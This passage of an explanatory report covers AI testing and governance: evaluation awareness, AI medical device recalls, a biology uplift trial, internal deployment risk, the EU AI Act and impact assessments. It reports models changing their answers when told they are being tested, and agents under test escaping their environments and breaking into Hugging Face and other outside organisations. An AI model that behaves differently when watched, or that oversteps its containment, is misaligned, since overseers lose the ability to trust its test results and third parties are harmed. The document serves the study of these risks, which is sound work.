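Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests, and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made the tests easy to identify.

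A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the team also looked for cases in which GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. All measures of awareness in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, which is perhaps the strongest argument for the method.

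None of this establishes how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured the effect of telling models about a test. Each of 20 language models played a national leader deciding whether to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to go to war on a scale from 0 to 100, ten times per scenario. It then did the same with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

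Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This change happened mainly because success and public support came to matter less. The models did not consistently give more weight to civilians.

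Chupilkin stresses that the experiment does not establish deception. The added sentence indicates what the tester cares about, and a model that tries to do what people want might follow that hint. Both versions were artificial exercises, so the 13-point drop does not measure the gap between tests and real use. But the drop gives testers a reason to run the same test with and without such hints. If the results differ, the provider should not use the better one as its estimate of behaviour after release.

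### Recalls of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes records of both the testing of medical devices before sale and the problems that follow, so researchers can study whether testing before sale is associated with fewer problems afterwards. Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not generally require a new trial on patients.

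*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance.

That last figure could mislead because many of the devices had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk in the first year was therefore about twice the yearly risk in the next two, which suggests that early use uncovers faults that clearance missed.

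Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. If 3% of devices with reported validation had a recall, that ratio would mean about 8% of devices without it did.

A second study gives a less certain answer. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall:

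| Clinical study reported | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is about threefold, much like Lee's, but it shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. At any given time, the rate of recalls was then 39% higher for devices with missing information than for those with a study (hazard ratio 1.39). The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes both no effect and a more than threefold increase. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk, because their standard was an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a study and 4.9% without one, and the intervals around these figures overlap almost completely.

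One reason for the smaller effect may be the type of product. Software sold as part of a machine was recalled in 12.1% of cases, compared with 2.1% for software sold alone, and a hardware fault can cause a recall however well the maker tested the AI. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems users reported after release, which is more questionable. If poor testing leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

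The two studies are not independent, since both used the FDA's 2024 list of AI devices and must have covered largely the same products. Neither can prove that validation prevents recalls, because a company that pays for a clinical study may also write better software and train its customers better. Wide sales also make recalls more likely, because a fault is more likely to be noticed in a device that a thousand hospitals use. This may help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls, although Lee and colleagues suggest investor pressure as a reason. A recall is also an imperfect sign of danger. A careful company may recall a product to correct a small fault, while a worse product stays on sale because nobody has noticed the harm.

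"Validated" can also refer to very different kinds of evidence. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren's sample, only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had public information about the study's design. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard by searching a public registry for trials, and found linked trials for 34 of 1,357 devices. Only three of those trials had a main measure directly concerning patients' health, such as survival. Most of the rest measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. None of the trials reported results by patients' language, so a problem like the one the triage tool had with patients who need an interpreter could have gone unnoticed. Abulibdeh and colleagues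 acknowledge that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, since the FDA also has information it does not publish.

The problems after release often came from something other than the algorithm. In Ren's data, the most common problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people used the product in ways the manufacturer had not expected. A test on stored images cannot reveal such problems because nobody uses the device during the test.

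### When ability does not turn into help

Tests of a model alone can also exaggerate a danger. Leading language models do better than experts on some written tests about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments, raising fears that they could help beginners make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help beginners in a real laboratory.

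Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitated parts of producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

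Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%, p = 0.76). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly all of the steps.

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

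The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a slight hindrance to a substantial boost.

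The trial also took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. AI companies had released newer models by then and have released many more since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, particularly for models connected to better tools. A provider deciding whether to release a model in late 2026 would need a new trial, with more participants or easier tasks, and would have to delay the release until it had the results.

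## Harm during development, before any release

A company that postpones a release to wait for test results may already be using the model in its own work. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff might have the model write software, look for security flaws or run experiments that help build its successor.

An AI system can cause harm before its release, although most risk management assumes that harm begins when a customer starts using it. That assumption is nearly true of the triage tool, since a half-trained model on the company's server cannot delay anyone's care. But the company also holds tens of thousands of patient records. If thieves copy them, the patients suffer whether or not the tool ever goes on sale, and if the company had no legal basis for collecting them, it violated the patients' rights before it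 trained anything. Those harms come from the data, but a general-purpose model that can run programs and connect to other computers can do damage itself during development.

### Why a test before release can come too late

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, set out this problem in January 2025. Makers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because those products mainly endanger the people who use them. METR argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while the company still has it to itself:

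| Danger | When it begins | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal the model's weights | As soon as the weights exist | Strong security |
| Employees misuse the model | When employees get access | Restricted access and monitoring |
| The model pursues goals its developers did not intend | During training or internal use | Monitoring, and stopping the training or use in time |

A test shortly before release cannot undo harm that happened during development. METR points out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end the danger from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling its own staff to stop using it, but somebody can still steal the weights while they sit unused on a server.

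METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build models that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before many employees use the model. METR also asks for published rules on how companies make these decisions and for stronger protection of whistleblowers. It still thinks testing before release is probably necessary.

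Forecasting looks like the weakest part of this programme. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour for a finished model were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change, and a model that nobody has trained yet must be harder to forecast. Testing before widespread internal use is more practical because the model exists by then.

Anthropic now holds a similar view about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, from the company's judgement rather than measurement, that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, explains why internal use matters: a model that does much of the work at an AI company could interfere with the training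 of its successors and with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

### The price of checking earlier

Earlier checks take time away from research, and more frequent checks are not always better. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive testing every three months. According to its own review, the company finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

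A company that stops to check may also fall behind rivals that do not. Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but it may still be right. If it is, it is a good reason for rules that bind every developer.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how good an early check was. Hospitals can complain about a released triage tool, and independent researchers can test it, but only employees and people the company invites can examine an unreleased model. So the earlier a check takes place, the more the public usually has to rely on the company's own account of it. METR proposes disclosure as a remedy, but concedes that openness sometimes conflicts with security and that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

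### Two break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, models under test harmed organisations that were not involved in the tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had left their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) describes both cases in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

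The four organisations did not have to be customers to be harmed. Testing led to the harm in these incidents, which complicates the usual advice to test more before release. A developer that tests an agent for dangerous abilities therefore has to contain it as though it already had them.

The Hugging Face case is close to METR's third danger. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave the case as one of two reasons for wanting to slow AI development, because the agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. An outsider could not estimate a failure rate from two incidents without knowing how many comparable tests the companies ran and whether they would have noticed every escape.

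### Does the AI Act apply to a model in testing?

Two paragraphs in Article 2 of the AI Act exempt research. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An experimental university model qualifies, but a model that a company intends to sell does not, because research is not its only purpose.

Article 2(8), which matters more to companies, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to these activities, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

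On a narrow reading, the Act does not cover the two break-ins, because both happened during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exemption also has a sensible aim, because without it a developer might have to meet the Act's requirements for every experiment it abandons after a week.

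The wider reading is based on Article 55, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must assess and reduce risks that arise from development, as well as from sale and use. If Article 2(8) excluded everything that happens before sale, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect. On this view, the Commission would be checking whether a company that already sells such models had properly assessed the risks of its research, not regulating the test itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a similar argument from people who spoke to Bloomberg.

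Much may depend on which models escaped. If a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, the testing did not take place "before" market placement, so Article 2(8) gives little protection. For an entirely new model, the wider reading rests on Article 55 alone and looks weaker.

The exception for real-world testing does not seem to cover an agent that breaks out of a simulation. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data, and a breakout is not such a trial. Even if the Act does not apply, the organisations that were hacked may have claims under ordinary liability law.

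The Act defines both market placement and putting into service as happening in the European Union, so a company that uses a new model only internally, in its California offices, has arguably done neither. The preamble says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, a preamble guides interpretation and does not create obligations by itself.

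### The Commission's questions

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. On 14 October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an EU investigation. According to Constantin, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Among other things, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

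The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that they could open that month or be delayed until January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. If it opens proceedings, it will have to take a position on the research exemption, and the companies could challenge that position in court.

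### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and sets out considerable work for providers to do before release.

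A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. During development it runs lighter evaluations at points fixed in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. It protects the weights against theft, including by insiders. Before release it carries out a full assessment, often with independent evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report on the model. It should continue with development, sale or use only if it considers the risks acceptable.

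So the Code treats development as a source of risk, but the deadline for reporting on a model depends on when the company places it on the market. The AI Office may therefore receive its first full account of a model after employees have worked with it for months, and may never receive one for a model that the company keeps to itself. Under the Code, companies should also report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, but whether a break-in by an unreleased model counts depends partly on the same dispute about the research exemption.

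### Anthropic's move from conditions to reports

Because the law is unsettled, much of what happens before release depends on rules that companies write for themselves. Anthropic's policy is an instructive example because of how it has changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

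Version 3.0 largely replaced these conditions in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often had not established whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

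The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own protection is worse. Otherwise it may pause but does not have to. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

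In place of the old conditions, the company publishes Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards and its reasons for continuing. It has revised the rules several times since:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduces Risk Reports every three to six months |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the company's freedom to pause |
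| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request outside review and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for analyses of single models between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Allows reports to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction |

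Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current.

A Risk Report covers every publicly released model. It covers a model in internal use only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, from misalignment or from automating research. Models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research always meet this condition.

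Suppose a model of that kind enters internal use the day after a Risk Report's cutoff date. That report may appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so the first report to cover the model could appear seven months after staff started using it. The policy shortens the wait by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses risks significantly beyond those Anthropic has already analysed in public. But the 30 days start when the company determines that the model meets this condition, rather than when staff first use it.

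External review is required only if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a given period, which makes a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such periods into one:

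$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

The gain would therefore be 81-fold, not 18-fold. The pace of progress also has to actually double, so the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a document on the newest released model, dated a day earlier, stated that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether a review was required. The policy requires a review when a model crosses the threshold, so on a literal reading the announcement may not have triggered that requirement. Anthropic had already agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR.

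### Who judges the company's judgement?

Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to report, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for continuing depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models. In a September essay that Ball quotes, Amodei conceded that, in the company's long safety documents, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

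The policy has some protection against a biased account. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. Employees may know the models best, but many have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally decide whether every leading developer's safety arguments are adequate.

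Amodei has also begun to favour giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making such evaluators part of future legislation and says that Anthropic has started working with them. This would address the complaint about visibility better than longer reports would, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

### Fourteen days before internal research use

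In the same essay, Amodei announced a limit on internal deployment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same.

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It says that no incident prompted the delay and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

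As worded, the 14-day rule leaves staff free to use a new model for other work from the first day, and it does not protect the weights from theft. Two weeks is also little time for testing, since the laboratory trial with beginners took eight weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting rule to an existing model for forecasting AI progress. In the forecasts, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The forecasts rest on many assumptions, but if they are roughly right, waiting slows research less than its opponents fear and gains much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

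Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a company be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has been able to use it for 90 days. The reasoning, as AdamYedidia (2026) summarises it in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, is that a company that does not trust a model with customers certainly should not trust it with research on its successor.

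Patel's rule would let outsiders find faults in a model before its developer used it to build the next one. It would also expose the public to those faults earlier and give companies a reason to release models whose misuse they cannot yet prevent. Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Under Patel's rule, it could not use those models to build their successors until 90 days after releasing them.

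## Assessing a system where it will be used

A deployment assessment examines the risks a system poses in one place and to the people there. Much of it involves collecting local facts and working out how they change the meaning of the provider's test results. For example, a hospital can find out in an afternoon how many of its patients need an interpreter, which the company that makes its triage tool could test for months without learning.

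### What a deployer can find out

How often a system's flags are right depends heavily on the share of true cases, which varies from place to place. In the earlier welfare example, the system catches 80% of faulty claims and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, and 10 or 20% of claims were assumed to be faulty. In a city where only 3% are faulty, the same system flags 24 faulty claims and 97 correct ones out of every 1,000 claims, so only about one flag in five is right. The provider can still honestly show every city the same test results, because the 80% and 10% rates have not changed.

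How many of those 97 people are investigated depends on the caseworkers. If they examine each flag with an open mind and drop 80% of the wrong ones, about 19 people go through a needless investigation. If they are overworked and drop only 20%, about 78 do. The provider can recommend a careful review, but only the city can see whether its caseworkers carry one out.

The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what the city does next. An innocent claimant may miss the rent if the city suspends payment during an investigation, but may suffer little more than worry if the city keeps paying and answers complaints within a week.

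A deployer can also ask the people affected what they think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for an official to decide on a benefit, for example for eight weeks, and getting a faster decision from AI with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful refusal. People on benefits rejected the AI significantly more often than others did. People not on benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Being able to appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. These were hypothetical choices, but a city council made up mostly of people who have never claimed benefits should probably not rely on its own intuition about whether claimants will trust a system.

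### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a disappointing local check comes from American hospitals. Hundreds of them used a model from Epic, a company that makes patient-record software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment with antibiotics. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

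The Michigan team measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the team found 63%.

At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have checked about eight patients to find each case. The model missed another 1,709 cases. Doctors had often acted without the model, and only 183 of the alerts, or one in 38, were for sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

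The new location may explain only part of the lower score. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so part of the drop could come from stricter measurement. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. If that is right, a hospital that installs the model without tuning it has no reason to expect the advertised performance.

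The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model did about as well as a coin toss when judged only on scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have picked up signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis, which may have made it look better than it was.

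Yet the same product apparently helped at a hospital in Cleveland. In a trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022, *Critical Care Medicine*), the hospital randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients with high scores to usual care or to care in which the doctor saw the warning and a pharmacist received a message. Patients in the second group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. This was a single trial, at a hospital where a pharmacist was ready to act on each warning and the patients had only just arrived. Nobody could have predicted the benefit from the accuracy figures in Michigan.

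### Who must assess rights under Article 27

Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to look at local conditions before they start using a system. They must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which sets out how their use of the system could affect people's rights. According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the duty applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, if they use a high-risk system from the Act's list of stand-alone uses. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. Any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance must also carry out a FRIA.

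This leaves large gaps. A city that screens job applicants with AI has to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software does not, although the applicants it rejects have the same right to equal treatment. The dosing assistant would also need no assessment if it were high-risk only as a medical device, because Article 27 does not cover the product route. A public hospital using the triage tool would have to do the assessment, since emergency triage is on the list.

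The provider initially decides whether a system counts as high-risk. Article 6 lets providers exempt a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a "preparatory task". If they do, the deployer has no duty under Article 27. When the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed organisations that make or use such systems, interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk.

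The assessment has six parts. At a public hospital, it might look like this for the triage tool:

| Required content | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The tool orders the waiting list, and a nurse can override it |
| Period and frequency of use | Every arrival, day and night, for two years |
| People and groups likely to be affected | 40,000 patients a year, including 4,000 who need an interpreter |
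| Specific risks of harm to them | Patients who need an interpreter may get too low a rank |
| Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | Nurses check the rank of every patient who needs an interpreter |
| What happens if harm occurs, including complaints | A named doctor can switch the tool off, and patients can complain in their own language |

The third and fourth rows are the most valuable, because the provider could hardly fill them in for every buyer. But the hospital also needs information from the provider, such as the tool's accuracy for different groups. If the provider never measured accuracy by language, the hospital may guess at the fourth row or leave the problem out.

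The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer can rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", which saves work but may hide local differences. For example, a hospital group might assess a system in a town where almost everyone speaks the national language, then reuse that assessment for a hospital where a third of patients do not speak it.

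The deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that one of the six parts has changed. Opening a children's ward would clearly be such a change. A gradual fall in the number of experienced nurses would be easier to miss, and Article 27 sets no date by which the hospital must review the assessment.

### How it differs from a data protection impact assessment

Many of these deployers already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the GDPR requires when handling personal data is likely to put people at high risk. In a DPIA, the hospital examines its legal basis for using the data, how much it collects, who can see them and when it deletes them. It uses the FRIA to examine how the system affects people, including whether patients who need an interpreter wait too long, which could happen even if the hospital handled every record lawfully.

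A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) overlap, because the GDPR protects people's rights and freedoms in general, so a thorough DPIA could cover discrimination. A DPIA must also address whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which is not one of the six parts of a FRIA. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from Catalonia, gives necessity and proportionality their own chapter in the DPIA part. The form is 64 pages long, which may explain why deployers want to avoid duplicating work.

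Under the 2024 wording of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) "shall complement" an existing data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In the newer text that RGPD reproduces, a deployer may refer to sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. Reusing the description of the software makes sense, but reusing the list of affected groups would be a mistake if the DPIA covered only people whose data the system processes. For example, a tool that moves one patient up a waiting list also moves others down, including some whom nurses ranked without it.

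### The AI Office's template

Article 27 also requires the AI Office to write a questionnaire for deployers. The office published a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the office invited deployers to try the draft on one of their systems. Deployers will have to use the final version when the duty starts to apply on 2 December 2027. The Commission also plans to offer it as an online tool.

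Organisations that want to start sooner can already use other guidance. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposed the main elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* announces a handbook from two human rights organisations that hope to make the assessments more than a compliance exercise.

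The people who will fill in the forms seem to want them short and concrete. FRA quotes a user of an asylum system who had no use for general advice such as "confirmation bias is bad". A deployer in education suggested that the EU provide an AI service to interview staff about their system and assess their answers. This would be convenient, but an assessor who accepts the result without thinking has the same problem as a nurse who just follows the list.

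### What organisations do now

For its report, FRA held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks.

Some of those interviewed had looked informally for discrimination. One employer tested its system for bias by sex and age, but the results led to no new measures. A user of an AI system for asylum cases called respect for the right to asylum one of the "unspoken premises" of the work. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

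When the interviews took place, the duties did not yet apply and no template existed. The 38 interviews also cannot establish how common a practice is across Europe. Awareness of discrimination had improved since the agency's previous study in 2020. But one provider's comment suggests that a good template alone will not solve the problem. The provider said that too few customers had asked about fundamental rights for the company to develop internal guidelines. If hospitals and cities do not ask for results by language or sex before they buy, providers have little commercial reason to produce them.

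Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA found a general lack of evidence about which measures work, and warned that overseers may trust the system too much or be biased themselves. A deployer that writes "a member of staff checks every decision" still needs to find out how often the staff catch a mistake.

### What the human rights institutions want

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), whose nearly 50 members are independent public bodies, has made ten recommendations on fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). The most important is that a deployer should first decide whether it needs AI. ENNHRI suggests adding the "zero questions" from a method developed at the Council of Europe, Europe's main human rights organisation. The deployer would answer whether AI is the best solution, whether it has considered alternatives without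 AI, and what would happen if it did not use the system.

This would be a change, because a deployer could fill in all six parts of Article 27 for a system that nobody needs. The Commission's draft follows those six parts, so it has no obvious place for the question. Asking it made a difference in Rotterdam, where a human rights assessment concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system, because of doubts about whether the system could be transparent and lawful enough.

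ENNHRI also wants every assessment team to include someone with expertise in fundamental rights, and worries that organisations will leave the assessment entirely to their data protection officer. It wants deployers to involve the people affected, particularly vulnerable groups, and to repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. It says deployers should give priority to severe harms even if they are unlikely, much as in the data protection authority's risk grid. They should consider harm to society as well as to individuals, and publish the fullest version of the assessment they can, so that people have enough information to complain.

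Small deployers could fairly object to the cost, since a town with one lawyer cannot assemble a team of specialists for every system it buys. A requirement to publish the assessment seems easier to meet, because the deployer has to write it anyway. The EU AI Act requires only a summary of the findings in a public EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration. A summary that says the city "identified and addressed risks of bias" gives a claimant almost nothing to use in an appeal.

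Outside scrutiny matters because deployers assess themselves. FRA (2025) argues in its press release that self-assessment works only with independent, well-funded oversight. ENNHRI counted at least 15 national human rights institutions that can demand documents under Article 77 of the Act and ask the authorities to test a system, but they must first suspect a problem.

### Pilots and parallel running

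An assessment on paper can identify groups who might be at risk, but it cannot measure how the system will treat them. For this the deployer needs a pilot, which is a limited trial on real cases. Running the system in parallel with the existing process is a cautious way to start:

1. The deployer fixes the version of the system and decides in advance which results would make it stop.
2. The system scores every new case.
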